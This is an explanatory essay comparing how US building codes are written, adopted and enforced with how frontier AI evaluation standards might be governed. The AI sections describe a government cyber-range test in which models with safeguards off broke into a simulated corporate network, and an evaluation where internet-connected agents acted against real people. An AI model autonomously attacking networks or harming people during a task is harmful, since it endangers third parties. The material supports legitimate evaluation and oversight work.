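# Who should write frontier AI evaluation standards: lessons from how building codes are made and enforced

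## How building codes and AI evaluation standards work

A building code sets minimum rules for constructing, altering and using buildings, such as how strong a floor must be, how many exits a building needs and how large a bedroom window must be. The United States has no national code. Private organisations draft a model code, a complete set of rules with no legal force of its own. States and cities turn it into law, often with amendments, and local building departments check the work. Frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, are tested for dangerous abilities by their developers and a few outside bodies, but nobody has yet settled who should fill the same roles for those tests: writing the rules, making them binding and checking that developers follow them.

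Fire insurers wrote the first American model code. Cities had passed building acts since the 1600s, but many had no inspectors to enforce them, according to Fine Homebuilding's *A History of U.S. Building Codes*. In 1866 a group of underwriters, who paid for the rebuilding when cities burned, formed the National Board of Fire Underwriters. The board published an electrical code in 1897 and a model building code in 1905. Building officials then began to organise, and by 1940 three regional organisations each had their own code, according to Mother Earth News' *A Short History of Building Codes*. In 1994 the three set up the International Code Council (ICC) to produce one national set. The ICC says the design and construction industry asked for this. The first full set appeared in 2000, and the ICC dates its merger with the regional bodies to 1 February 2003. According to the ICC, all fifty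 states had adopted its codes by 2007, though not all the same codes or editions.

### One rule from proposal to certificate

The ICC's residential code, for example, requires a bedroom to have an "emergency escape and rescue opening", which can be a door or a window big enough to climb out of, as Fine Homebuilding's *Emergency Escape and Rescue Openings* (2019) explains. The rule exists because people die in fires while asleep, according to the *Emergency Escape and Rescue Window Egress Detail* that the City of San Clemente, California, gives to builders. By the time a sleeping person wakes, the fire may have cut off the hallway.

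The opening must have at least 5.7 square feet of clear space (5 at ground level), be at least 24 inches high and 20 inches wide, and have its bottom edge no more than 44 inches above the floor. A window with only the minimum height and width is too small, because 20 by 24 inches is only 3.3 square feet. To reach 5.7 square feet, a 20-inch-wide opening must be about 41 inches high, and a 24-inch-high opening must be about 34 inches wide. The City of Salina, Kansas, says the minimums are based on the room needed to set a ladder in the opening and for a firefighter to get through it in full gear, including breathing apparatus.

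A change to the rule on emergency escape openings starts as a written proposal. The International Code Council's *BCAC IRC 3-2/IBC 10-4 Emergency Escape and Rescue Openings* (2018) contains a committee's drafts for a series of eleven proposals, each with the old and new wording, a reason and a statement about cost. Most of the changes are minor cleanup. One draft replaces "sill height" with the height of the bottom of the clear opening, because readers can take "sill" to mean several things. Another removes a ban on openings that need "special knowledge" to operate, because it is too open to interpretation. Proposers can only suggest wording. The ICC's voting members decide whether it enters the next edition, and being in the published code does not by itself make it binding on builders.

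A model code becomes law when a government adopts it, commonly by citing its title and edition. The government can also change the text. Minnesota kept the ICC's size requirements but exempted basements that were built before August 2008 and are being repaired or altered, provided that sprinklers protect the basement and the way out of it (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2015). Unlike the ICC, a state or city can therefore require everyone within its borders to comply and can grant exemptions.

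The local building department takes over from here. The owner or builder applies for a permit and submits drawings, and departments publish guidance on what to draw. The City of Saint Paul (2023) reprints the required sizes almost word for word, while Permit Sonoma's *CNI-020 Emergency Escape and Rescue Windows, California Residential Code* lists where those sizes apply: new homes, new bedrooms, and new windows in old homes. Some guidance covers awkward cases, such as replacement windows. Under the City of Sacramento's *Window Replacement Guidelines*, a contractor fitting one can rely on the code in force when the house got its permit.

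A plan reviewer then compares the drawings with the adopted code, checking, for example, that every bedroom has an opening and that the chosen window provides at least 5.7 square feet when open. (A double-hung window opens to only about half its height because one sash slides behind the other.) The reviewer can send the drawings back, and work cannot lawfully begin without a permit. During construction, an inspector visits at set points, typically after the frame is up and again at the end, and can refuse to pass the work, order a correction or, in serious cases, stop the job. Finally, the building official issues a certificate of occupancy, which allows people to live in the house. An undersized window can delay the certificate, so the owner has a strong reason to fix it.

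The inspector in this example needs a tape measure and the text of the adopted code. Other people decided years earlier how large a firefighter to assume and how much safety a homeowner should pay for.

### Testing whether a model can break into a network

An evaluation of a frontier model is a planned test of what the model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. Hacking is one of the most closely watched abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, previously tested it with adapted "capture the flag" puzzles, which are self-contained hacking exercises. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these puzzles proved too simple and unrealistic for advanced models. AISI now builds cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks of machines, services and weaknesses through which a model must carry an attack from first access to final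 goal.

Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, imitates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. The designers planted a route for the model to find in earlier ranges, but not in this one. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, at a median cost of about $168.

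For those twelve successes, AISI had the models' safeguards against hacking requests switched off. No security staff monitored or defended the network, and the models had no internet access. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, roughly what an attacker with an existing foothold would have. AISI plans to test the intended and actual starting points separately next time.

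### What a standard for such a test can fix

An evaluation standard is a shared rule about testing that can specify what to measure, how to run the test, and which results trigger which duties.

How capable a model appears can depend a good deal on what is measured. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones on a suite that requires finding new flaws in real software and hardware. With Zero Energy included, there are three valid answers to how well this model hacks. Whoever writes a standard has to decide which one counts, and that depends on what kind of attack they fear most.

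How to run the test is mostly a matter for engineers and statisticians. Standards in other fields go to great lengths here. The US rules for testing children's car seats specify the temperature at which to wash the test dummies' clothes, a detail that the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) evidently enjoyed. For a hacking test the list would include at least these:

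- **Effort.** A model with more time may succeed where it failed before. AISI attached a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) to its February 2026 estimate of how fast hacking ability was growing, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* noted.
- **Repetition.** The same input can produce different outputs, so MLCommons, an industry group that builds AI benchmarks, argues for repeated measurement. Even twelve successes out of twelve leave some doubt: if the runs are independent, a model that succeeds 78% of the time will produce such a streak about once in twenty. When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, they published 95% confidence intervals in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).
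- **Leaked answers.** A model may have seen a public test during training. OpenAI had this worry about ExploitBench and built a second version from 20 recently disclosed flaws.
- **Containment.** The test itself can do damage. In an AISI evaluation that allowed internet access, agents acted against real people, and the institute paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened its controls, as the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes.

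These conditions also make a pass stronger evidence than a failure. Twelve break-ins prove that the ability exists, but AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded where it failed if it had been given more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The last part, the duty, is different in kind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own rulebook for dangerous abilities, requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches its "High" threshold, and during development too for one that reaches "Critical". A model reaches Critical for hacking if, for instance, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its Zero Energy result supports OpenAI's Critical rating of both Astra models.

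The thresholds are based on a definition of severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says it chose to set the bar high. No experiment could have determined whether the limit should be thousands of deaths or hundreds, or how sure OpenAI should be before releasing a model. Those are judgements about acceptable risk, and the people who would bear the risk have as good a claim to make them as the people who ran the test.

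Setting the minimum size of an escape window also takes both measurement and judgment. A study can measure who fits through an opening, but someone has to decide how much margin to require and from whom. State fire safety staff in Minnesota took part in a study at a large window manufacturer to find the smallest opening that would work in existing homes. The answer was 4.5 square feet, which the Minnesota Department of Public Safety says is now in the state fire code, compared with 5.7 for a new house. Firefighters need the same space in both, so the lower figure presumably reflects the cost of enlarging an opening in an existing wall.

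Technical and political questions overlap somewhat. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that value judgements about AI are hard to separate from technical details, and gives the example of deciding how thoroughly to test a system. Zero Energy supports this point. Putting a live security team on the network might turn some of those successes into failures, so a developer who disliked a threshold could argue about the test conditions instead of the threshold. Still, evidence can largely settle an argument about token limits, but not one about how many deaths count as severe.

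### Prescriptive rules and performance requirements

Rules in both fields come in two forms. A prescriptive rule specifies exactly what to do, as the 5.7-square-foot requirement does. A performance requirement specifies the result and leaves the method open. A code can combine the two. For an escape window below ground, the code sets the size of the pit outside it to the inch, but for drainage it requires only a "proper" result, achieved through the foundation drains or "by an approved alternative method". Salina accepts a pit with a sump pump and invites builders to propose another method to the building official.

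OpenAI's internal rules also include both prescriptive and performance requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a prescriptive rule that gives staff 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority monitoring alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The Preparedness Framework's central rule is a performance requirement. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the framework states that the examples in its appendix are not a checklist. A developer can show that it has met such a requirement with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is under control. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

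Almost anyone can check a prescriptive rule, but following it may not achieve its purpose. A window of the right size is useless for escape behind a locked grille, so the code needed another clause about grilles. A performance requirement accommodates new designs better, but it gives more power to whoever approves the result. An official who rules on a drainage scheme is writing a small part of the rule, and whoever decides what counts as "sufficiently minimize" is writing much more of it.

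### Writing, adopting and auditing

Governing by standards involves writing, adopting and auditing. Writing means drafting and updating the rule. Adopting means making it binding, and so deciding what risk the public will accept. Auditing means checking, from outside the company or building site, that the tests and safeguards are as claimed; for buildings, this is inspection. In the Minnesota bedroom case, these jobs fall mainly to the ICC, the state and the city, respectively. The roles overlap, since the state's fire safety staff helped find the 4.5-square-foot figure and applied it as policy before it became code.

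OpenAI handled nearly every step of setting and applying the standard for the first Critical model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The framework it had written and bound itself to follow called for a halt to further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some of the work and continued some under stricter controls. On 1 September it declared in a single post that Astra met the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The framework leaves the final decision to OpenAI's leadership, with oversight by a board committee, and provides for outside testing when the company thinks a release warrants it and testers are available. Laws in Europe and some US states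 now also put duties on developers. AISI later tested what the Astra models could do on Zero Energy with safeguards off, but this test could not show whether the safeguards hold.

The argument for letting the same body do more than one of these jobs is that the people who best understand what a frontier model can do mostly work for the company that built it, and a rule drafted without them may test the wrong thing. But a developer that sets its own threshold and then judges whether it has met the conditions for release has a conflict of interest, because it loses money each time it decides that it hasn't.

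## The voting rules of code-writing organisations

Unlike OpenAI, a home builder can't set its own safety rules. Builders may propose rules to the International Code Council (ICC), argue for them and sit on the committees that review them, but almost all the final voters work for governments. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes fire codes, lets companies vote too, under national rules meant to stop any one interest from dominating.

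### From proposal to final vote

The ICC's procedure is in its Council Policy 28. ICC's *2025 Group B Proposed Changes to the I-Codes* (2025) reprints the version of February 2025, under which the organisation completed its 2027 codes. A three-year cycle runs as follows:

1. Anyone may propose a change. The proposal needs exact wording, a reason, supporting evidence and an estimate of its immediate effect on construction costs, unless it only edits or clarifies the text.
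2. A committee hears the proposal in public. Anyone may attend free of charge and speak, typically for two minutes plus one for rebuttal, according to the International Code Council. The committee then approves, modifies or disapproves the proposal by simple majority and must give a reason.
3. Anyone who disagrees may file a comment. About six months later the same committee holds a second hearing on the proposals that drew comments.
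4. Anyone may file a further "public comment" on the results. At the public comment hearing, government voters debate the proposals that drew one. They pass or reject all the others in a single vote, without testimony.
5. A few weeks later, eligible voters can vote online on the debated proposals. Those who voted at the hearing may change their minds. The ICC combines both sets of votes and counts only each person's last one.

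The cycle that ended in July 2026 dealt with more than 2,300 changes, according to ICC (2026). For the debated ones, the majority needed depends on what the committee decided at its second hearing:

| Committee's decision | To approve as written | To approve with changes | To reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve as written | Simple majority | Two-thirds | Simple majority |
| Approve with changes | Two-thirds | Simple majority for the committee's changes, two-thirds for others | Simple majority |
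| Disapprove | Two-thirds | Two-thirds | Simple majority |

A proposal that reaches none of these majorities fails. The rules therefore favour the existing text and give the committee a lot of influence. If the committee has rejected a proposal, supporters need two votes for every one against. This makes it harder for voters mobilised over a single issue to pass a change the committee thinks unsound. It also makes a committee seat valuable, especially since the committee's decision on a proposal without public comments stands unless voters reject the whole package.

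The ICC's Board appoints the committees on the advice of another appointed body, the Codes and Standards Council. Regulators must hold at least a third of the seats, but no industry's share is capped, so members from outside government can form a majority. The conflict-of-interest rule requires members to withdraw from matters in which they have an "undisclosed" financial interest. A manufacturer's employee who has disclosed the interest may apparently vote on a rule about the manufacturer's product, though not on their own proposal. The ICC presumably accepts this because many of the people who understand a product work for the company that makes it.

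Similarly, anyone may propose a change, but proposers have to supply their own evidence, which is easier for a manufacturer with a testing laboratory than for a tenants' group. The ICC doesn't vouch for the quality of that evidence. Its standing committees partly reduce this imbalance by drafting proposals themselves, as one did for escape windows.

Three years is a long time to wait for a code change when a new hazard appears. If there is an immediate threat to health and safety, the Board can pass an emergency amendment by a two-thirds vote, and members vote later on whether to ratify it. A slower route for errors, conflicts between codes and previously unknown hazards requires approval by three-quarters of the committee members who vote, a public comment period, and approval by two-thirds of the Codes and Standards Council. Its ballots and waiting periods alone take about four months.

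### Why only officials cast the final vote

The ICC reserves the final vote for these voters because they work for agencies that protect public health and safety and "have no financial stake in the outcome", as its guide to an earlier version of the process puts it. Before voting online, they must declare that they won't vote on a change that would directly benefit them or a company they have business ties with. The Board can rewrite most of the procedure, but its policy is to keep government-only voting unless two-thirds of the voting members who respond agree to change it. A small group of honorary members, whom the Board nominates for outstanding service and the voting members confirm, can also vote, according to ICC (2021).

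Building officials with no financial stake in a code can still have other interests in what it says. They have to enforce what they approve, and some may dislike a requirement that is hard to inspect or that makes housing in their city more expensive. Still, the voting rule blocks the most obvious abuse, in which companies vote directly for requirements that sell their products or save them money.

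A government's votes rise with its population, but not in proportion. EECC (2016), an energy-efficiency coalition, lists four voters for up to 50,000 people, eight for up to 150,000 and twelve above that. ICC's *Governmental Member* still gives a range of four to twelve. A town of 5,000 therefore has one vote for every 1,250 residents, while a city of three million has one for every 250,000. Some places have more votes because a county's fire and building departments can each hold a membership. One person who represents several members gets only one vote.

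This keeps a few big cities from deciding everything, but it makes small towns attractive to anyone looking for votes. Membership is cheap. The Portland Cement Association's undated page *How does one become a voting member of the International Code Council?* lists dues of $135 a year for four votes and $370 for twelve. It describes supporting and educating government members as key to the industry's influence. EECC, which campaigned for energy efficiency, gave its supporters instructions for filling every voting place a jurisdiction had. Both groups understood that they could help choose the voters even though they couldn't vote themselves.

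A membership deadline limits last-minute recruiting. Governments must now apply at least 180 days before the public comment hearing, so the deadline for the 2027 codes was 21 October 2025. The deadline used to fall much earlier in the cycle. According to the National Association of Home Builders' *Local Code Officials Have Until March 8 to Apply For or Renew* (2024), local governments needed to apply by 8 March 2024, before the first committee hearing. The ICC revised the section on applications that April, so a group that lost in committee in October 2024 had nearly a year to find new member governments before the final vote. Members could also name or replace individual voters until 30 days before the hearing.

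The number of confirmed government voters rose from 1,573 in March 2024 (ICC, *Code Development Process*, 2024) to 4,239 in April 2026 (ICC, *Code Development Process*, 2026). Recruitment may explain some of the increase, but voters have to confirm their status once in each cycle, and many existing voters probably did so only as the vote approached.

Few officials can study hundreds of technical changes, so outside groups advise them how to vote. AWC (2026), the wood industry's trade association, circulated recommendations for the 2026 online vote, all supporting the hearing's results. NAHB also offered a guide, and so did building officials in Oregon (OBOA's *2027 ICC I-Codes Voter Guide*). The ICC requires voters to acknowledge that it endorses no such guide and that they don't have to follow one. Voters must also declare that they have informed themselves or that their government is directing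 their vote, but nobody tests whether they have informed themselves.

### Changes for the 2027 codes

The ICC added the second committee hearing in the 2024–2026 cycle. It also merged its two final votes, one for each half of its codes, into a single vote in the spring of the third year. ICC's *2024/2025/2026 International Code Council Code Development Schedule Now Available* gives more in-depth vetting of proposals as the reason. The next cycle will keep the second hearing, according to ICC's *Call for Committee* (2025).

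More vetting takes more time. According to an ICC comparison, the old cycle had 36 days of hearings and the new one had 48 on the original schedule, though the last hearing finished early. Registration is free, but flights and hotels cost money, and the committee hearings run in two parallel tracks, so a group that wants to follow everything must send at least two people. Under ICC's *Notice of 2026 Public Comment Hearing Schedule* (2026), people could speak at the final hearing, in Hartford in April 2026, only in person, and everyone else could watch a stream. Online voting lets a small town vote without making the trip, but the town must still send someone if it wants to persuade other voters at the hearing.

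Home builders had the resources to take part in writing the codes. According to *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026), by the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), NAHB staff and committee members testified at every stage, and its members sat on most of the code committees, including the main ones for houses.

NAHB also supported a new "three strikes" rule, under which a proposal that fails at both committee hearings and at the public comment hearing does not go to the online ballot. Suppose the committee has rejected a proposal twice, and 100 officials then vote on it at the public comment hearing, 60 for and 40 against. The motion to reject fails, and so does the motion to approve, which needs 67 votes. The ICC records a third disapproval and drops the proposal, even though most officials at the hearing supported it and more than 4,000 other eligible voters never got to vote on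 it. Without the rule, the proposal would go to the online ballot, where it would still need a two-thirds majority.

The rule prevents absent voters from reviving a proposal that people who heard the arguments have rejected. NAHB wanted it because online voters had revived several such proposals in the disputed 2021 energy code. Members had raised a related complaint after the 2016 votes and asked for a minimum online turnout. The Board instead added the hearing votes to the final count, according to ICC's *Board Actions Feedback Report*. The drawback of the new rule is that a little over a third of the voters at one hearing can now defeat a proposal that a committee opposes. Stricter wildfire requirements based on California's were among the proposals defeated this way.

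Proposers also have to be more precise about cost. In 2019, the earlier text in ICC's *CP#28-05* (2005) required them to state only whether a change would raise, lower or not affect the cost of construction. They must now estimate the immediate cost, which makes an expensive requirement harder to hide. But they do not have to quantify injuries prevented or later savings, so a hurried voter may notice only the cost estimate.

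### Letting interest groups vote

NFPA gives its technical committees more of the decision. PHCPPros' *NFPA's New Regulations for Standards Development* reports that NFPA revises each code every three to five years and that each revision takes about two years. A simple majority can carry a motion at a committee meeting, but the motion then needs two-thirds approval on a written ballot, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Fire Side Chat*. The ballot prevents the members who attend a meeting from deciding for those who are absent. People outside the committee can submit ideas and comments but have less influence than members.

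Those who still object can give notice of a motion for NFPA's annual technical meeting, where the wider membership votes. Turnout can be small. In 2026, a motion to amend the code for filling stations and repair garages passed by 128 votes to 73 (NFPA, 2026).

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits NFPA and many other standards organisations and sets minimum rules for how they work. Under ANSI (2025), anyone with a direct and material interest may take part, and committees should balance producers, users and others. The usual test of balance is that no interest category holds more than a third of the seats on a committee for safety standards, or a majority on a committee for other standards.

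ANSI lets each organisation set its own ballot threshold. In the example it gives, more than half the members must return a ballot, and two-thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, must be in favour. Under this rule, the cap on each category's seats is much weaker when turnout is low. On a committee of 30, no category could have more than ten seats. If everyone votes, approval takes 20 votes, so a category with ten seats needs ten more from outside. If only 16 vote, including all ten from that category, approval takes 11, so it needs only one.

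The effect of the balance rule also depends on how the organisation sorts people into categories. ANSI requires committee members to disclose relevant funding and forbids inventing categories to get round the rule. But a company that makes insulation and a contractor that installs it could count as producer and user, even though both would gain from a rule requiring more insulation. Enforcement is fairly gentle. ANSI describes the one-third cap as the historical criterion and may approve another. It prescribes outreach when a committee is unbalanced, and nobody has to test for dominance unless an interested party alleges it in writing.

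By ANSI's measure, the ICC's final vote is about as unbalanced as a vote can be, since one category holds all but 175 of the places. The ICC bars industry from that vote but doesn't limit its share of committee seats. ANSI's rules do limit each interest's share of a committee, but they let interested parties decide. The ICC now uses both methods, having moved its energy code to a separate standards process in which, it says, no interest category should exceed a third of the committee. Neither method guarantees a seat to the people who will live in the buildings, and ANSI lists consumers and the directly affected public only as categories that an organisation might add.

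### Appeals and income

A person who thinks an ICC committee or vote broke the rules can appeal, but not just because the online vote reversed the hearing's result. The ICC's Board controls much of the oversight. It appoints the committee that validates the votes, and it decides how to respond to any irregularity, which can include setting aside the online result. In 2026 the validation committee found no irregularities. The Board is elected by officials who attend the ICC's annual meeting, so it is accountable to voters, but mainly to those who travel to the meeting.

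People who object to a vote at NFPA's technical meeting have 20 days to appeal to its Standards Council. ANSI normally hears complaints about how an organisation developed a standard only after that organisation's own appeals process has finished, and the person appealing must prove harm. These appeals concern procedure, so the person appealing can establish that a committee ignored an objection, but generally not that it chose the wrong window size.

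Code-writing organisations sell their codes, which gives them a reason to publish new editions and protect their copyright. Code sales are a fairly small part of the ICC's business, though. It took in $109.9 million in 2024, according to tax data published by ProPublica. *Decoding the International Code Council*, a blog's reading of the same filing, puts about $65 million of this under conformity assessment, which includes product evaluation, product testing and inspection, and $14 million under certification. Sales, probably of books, brought in $6.8 million and royalties about $1.8 million, together some 8% of revenue. Paid digital access may add to that. The ICC therefore earns much of its income from companies that want to show they comply with the rules it writes. This gives it a larger incentive to keep its codes in wide use, because product makers then need evaluations against them.

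### What written procedures leave out

Under the rules, a builder has no vote on the ICC's final ballot, but a committee can have a non-government majority. The rules don't show how often that happens or how such a majority votes. NAHB reports that it got the outcome it wanted on 85% of the proposals affecting residential construction in the latest cycle. That figure may overstate its influence, because a group can score well by opposing proposals that would have failed anyway. NAHB also lost on some important proposals, including one extending flood requirements to a larger area. Council Policy 28 doesn't mention private arrangements over committee seats, such as the one the ICC had with the home builders. The ICC publishes vote totals and hearing videos but keeps each official's vote secret, so outsiders can't use its published results to check whether the officials an industry recruited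 voted as it wanted.

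## What the record of code votes shows about industry influence

The best-documented fight over a model code concerns the ICC's energy code, which sets minimum levels of insulation, window performance and equipment efficiency for new buildings. Home builders held reserved seats on committees. Cities won the final vote in 2019 by turning out in large numbers. Industry groups then used appeals to the ICC's Board to remove requirements that voters or committees had approved.

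### Four votes out of eleven

NAHB and the ICC signed an agreement on 9 February 2002 and amended it in 2005. ICC (2021) told three members of Congress that the agreement lets NAHB nominate people from the home-building industry for a third of the voting seats on the residential code committees, plus one seat on each of several committees for other buildings. The ICC's Board must approve the nominees. In return, NAHB promised a "clear and definitive statement of support" for adopting the residential code at every level of government, according to Fine Homebuilding's *Critics Claim Agreement Helps Home-Building Industry Block Tougher Energy Codes*. In May 2011 the Board extended the arrangement to the energy code.

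The ICC needed states to adopt its new national code. It says it valued the builders' participation because they are among the code's main users. Ron Jones, a former NAHB board member, told the New York Times that the builders "took them hostage" by threatening to promote other codes. On either account, NAHB could bargain with its help in persuading governments to adopt the code.

Other groups had similar deals besides the builders. The pool industry nominates a third of the committee for the swimming pool code, and the American Gas Association proposes half the members of the fuel gas committee. Fire chiefs and state fire marshals, who are not part of industry, also have reserved seats.

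Few outsiders knew the terms. Earthjustice, an environmental law firm, sent open-records requests to ICC Board members who worked for states and cities, and the ICC eventually let an Earthjustice lawyer read and summarise the agreement. The public learned of it in October 2019 from a New York Times report, *Secret Deal Helped Housing Industry Stop Tougher Rules on Climate Change* (Flavelle, 2019), which put the builders' share at four of the 11 voting seats on two committees. NAHB called the idea of a secret pact "ludicrous". An ICC vice president said everyone involved in code development knew about the agreement, but acknowledged that the ICC had not disclosed it publicly.

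Each committee had 12 members, but the chair voted only to break a tie. With all 11 others voting, approval took six votes, so the four builders could block a change if two of the other seven members joined them. Under a two-thirds rule, approval would have taken eight votes, and the builders could have blocked any change on their own.

Four seats can greatly change a proposal's chances. If each member of an 11-person committee independently has a 70% chance of supporting a proposal, the committee approves it about 92% of the time. Replacing four members with firm opponents lowers that to about 33%. The lower figure assumes that the builders vote together. Greg Ugalde, NAHB's chairman at the time, denied this and said the association's nominees made up their own minds.

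Approval did require a two-thirds majority later, when government officials voted on a proposal the committee had rejected. With 900 officials voting, opponents could defeat it with 301 votes, instead of the 450 needed under a simple majority rule. The ICC defends this as giving weight to the committee's expertise.

NAHB has done well in committee. In 2015 it reported that committees had agreed with it on 81% of the 259 proposals on which it took a position, and had approved only 6% of the proposals it opposed without changes. After the 2022 hearings, NAHB (2022) reported success on 90% of residential code proposals and 79% of all proposals. Its success rate outside the residential code must therefore have been below 79%. Builders have a third of the seats on the residential committees and far fewer elsewhere, so one would expect this pattern if seats affected results. But NAHB also knows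 more about houses than about other buildings and probably argues its case better on residential proposals.

### Energy savings before and after 2011

Critics of the agreement point to how little the energy code improved after the builders gained their seats. The estimates below for 2009 and 2012 come from HuffPost's *ICC in a Pickle After Developers Argue City Voting Rights* (2021), and those for 2015 and 2018 come from Fine Homebuilding. The ICC gave the 2021 figure in its letter to Congress and the 2024 figure in *The International Code Council Board of Directors Makes Final Decision* (2024).

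| Edition | Estimated gain in efficiency | How the ICC decided on changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 11% over the 2006 edition | No reserved builder seats on the energy committee |
| 2012 | 37% over the 2006 edition | No reserved builder seats on the energy committee |
| 2015 | Less than 1% over the previous edition, for homes | A third of the seats reserved |
| 2018 | Less than 2% over the previous edition, for homes | A third of the seats reserved |
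| 2021 | 8–14% over the previous edition, for homes | A third of the seats reserved, record turnout in the final vote |
| 2024 | About 6.5% over the previous edition, for homes | Board-appointed committees, no reserved seats, no final government vote |

These estimates don't all measure the same thing. The US Department of Energy, for example, calculated that the 2009 and 2012 editions together cut homeowners' energy costs by 32%. But differences in method are unlikely to explain a drop from gains of that size to 1 or 2%.

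The timing fits the critics' explanation, but it also fits others. The 2009 and 2012 editions may have used up the cheapest improvements, leaving expensive ones such as triple-glazed windows. Officials may also have been reluctant to tighten a code that many states hadn't caught up with. As late as 2021, about a third of states were still on the 2009 edition or had weakened a later one, according to the ICC. The ICC also introduced online voting in 2013, so the pool of people casting final votes changed at about the same time as the committee. Two editions on each side of 2011 are too few to separate these causes.

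The ICC told Congress that it had never analysed how the make-up of its committees affects the energy code. Academic studies of code votes also appear scarce, so most of the evidence comes from the parties to the dispute and from journalists.

### The 2019 vote

Kim Havey, the sustainability director of Minneapolis, wanted more efficient buildings, but the largest ones came under a state code based on the ICC's model code. He learned that he could register to vote on the model code. The Energy-Efficient Codes Coalition (EECC) and the U.S. Conference of Mayors were telling officials in health, housing, utilities and sustainability departments across the country that they could register too. Fort Collins, Colorado, registered 30 voters.

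According to the ICC's *Report on the Code Development Process* (2020), 2,026 of 8,261 eligible voters took part. The ICC received 696 applications for voting places in the last ten days before the September deadline, 186 of them on the final day. The New Buildings Institute (NBI), which promotes efficient buildings, reports in its submission *Combined Appeal Hearing* (2020) that 1,248 people voted on the energy code alone. At the hearing in Las Vegas a few weeks before the online vote, no energy proposal had drawn more than 64 votes, and one had drawn three. Even if all 64 people had voted against a proposal, 128 online votes in favour would have given it a two-thirds majority.

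The online vote reversed the hearing's result on 37 proposals, all related to energy. Twenty of these had failed both in committee and at the hearing, and no proposal had ever before passed after failing at both stages.

Those twenty proposals are better evidence than the efficiency figures, because different groups voted on them within a few months and reached different results. The votes show that turnout could overcome the builders' seats, but not that the seats had been the only obstacle. Builders had no votes at the Las Vegas hearing, yet none of the twenty won the two-thirds majority it needed from the officials there. NAHB also notes that six proposals on the advocates' list had received one vote or none in committee. Even if all four builders had supported them, each would have had at most five of 11 votes.

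### Who counts as a building official

NAHB and Leading Builders of America, which represents large builders, argued that many of the new voters should never have qualified. The ICC's bylaws admit any government body that deals with laws on "public health, safety, and welfare", which describes most government bodies. In *Written Submission of National Association of Home Builders In Support of Appeal*, Drumheller complained that Boston had registered seven bodies, including its city council and its water and sewer commission. A city of Boston's size can have 12 voters per member, so seven memberships could in principle carry 84 votes, more than anyone cast on an energy proposal in Las Vegas. He also pointed out that a police officer could vote on the energy code under the same definition.

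ICC staff checked the 124 new government members that took part and all 2,026 voters, and found that every one met the definition. Two members had applied late, but their votes hadn't changed any result. Craig Drumheller represented NAHB on the five-person validation committee, which unanimously certified the vote in March 2020. The committee also voted 3–2 to tell the Board that the energy results matched a particular voting guide.

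The Energy-Efficient Codes Coalition issued the voting guide. The National Association of Home Builders found that the 108 proposals in the guide were also the 108 that drew the most votes, which suggests that many people used it to decide where to vote. The New Buildings Institute (NBI) replied that only 36 voters had cast exactly as many votes as one of the guide's three versions recommended. That is a weak test, because someone who followed all but one recommendation would not be counted. NBI's totals average about 100 votes per person, close to the number recommended in one version of the guide. Ballots are secret, so the number of people who followed the guide is unknown.

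Anne Anderson, an engineer who later heard the builders' appeal, gave HuffPost another reason for suspicion. She said the author of a battery storage proposal had found an error in it and asked people to vote it down, but it passed anyway.

So cities and advocates probably voted largely as a bloc, but the builders had tried to organise votes too. NAHB issued its own guide for the 2016 vote, and by NBI's count the results matched 39 of its 50 energy recommendations (78%), compared with 89% for EECC's guide in 2019. In 2016 an NAHB committee chair called low turnout among officials "a real problem". Before the 2022 vote, NAHB asked each member to present NAHB's case to at least one code official.

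The two blocs had different interests, though. Most city officials had nothing to gain personally from thicker insulation, whereas each requirement raises a builder's costs. Not all advocates were disinterested. *Staff Analysis Memo* (Pfeiffer, 2020) records a complaint by Leading Builders of America that EECC's members included groups with commercial interests in the outcome.

### The builders' case on cost

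NAHB's substantive objection was that the new requirements would make houses too expensive. Howard (2020), in *NAHB Appeal of the ICC 2019 Group B Code Cycle*, estimated that the twenty proposals could add more than $10,000 to the price of a house in some climates, and that each extra $1,000 prices about 158,000 households out of a new home. Those figures leave out the savings on energy bills. But a family that can't get the mortgage doesn't receive those savings, and it may stay in an older house that is less safe and less efficient.

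This is a reason to involve builders in drafting. They know what a rule costs to carry out and which details will fail on site, and a sustainability director may know neither. Their calculations still need checking. Anderson, a longtime NAHB member, said that insulation costing $1,000 and saving $42 a year in Georgia or Florida would take 100 years to pay for itself. It would take about 24 years, which may still be too long for someone who expects to move, but the insulation is a more reasonable purchase than Anderson's figure suggests.

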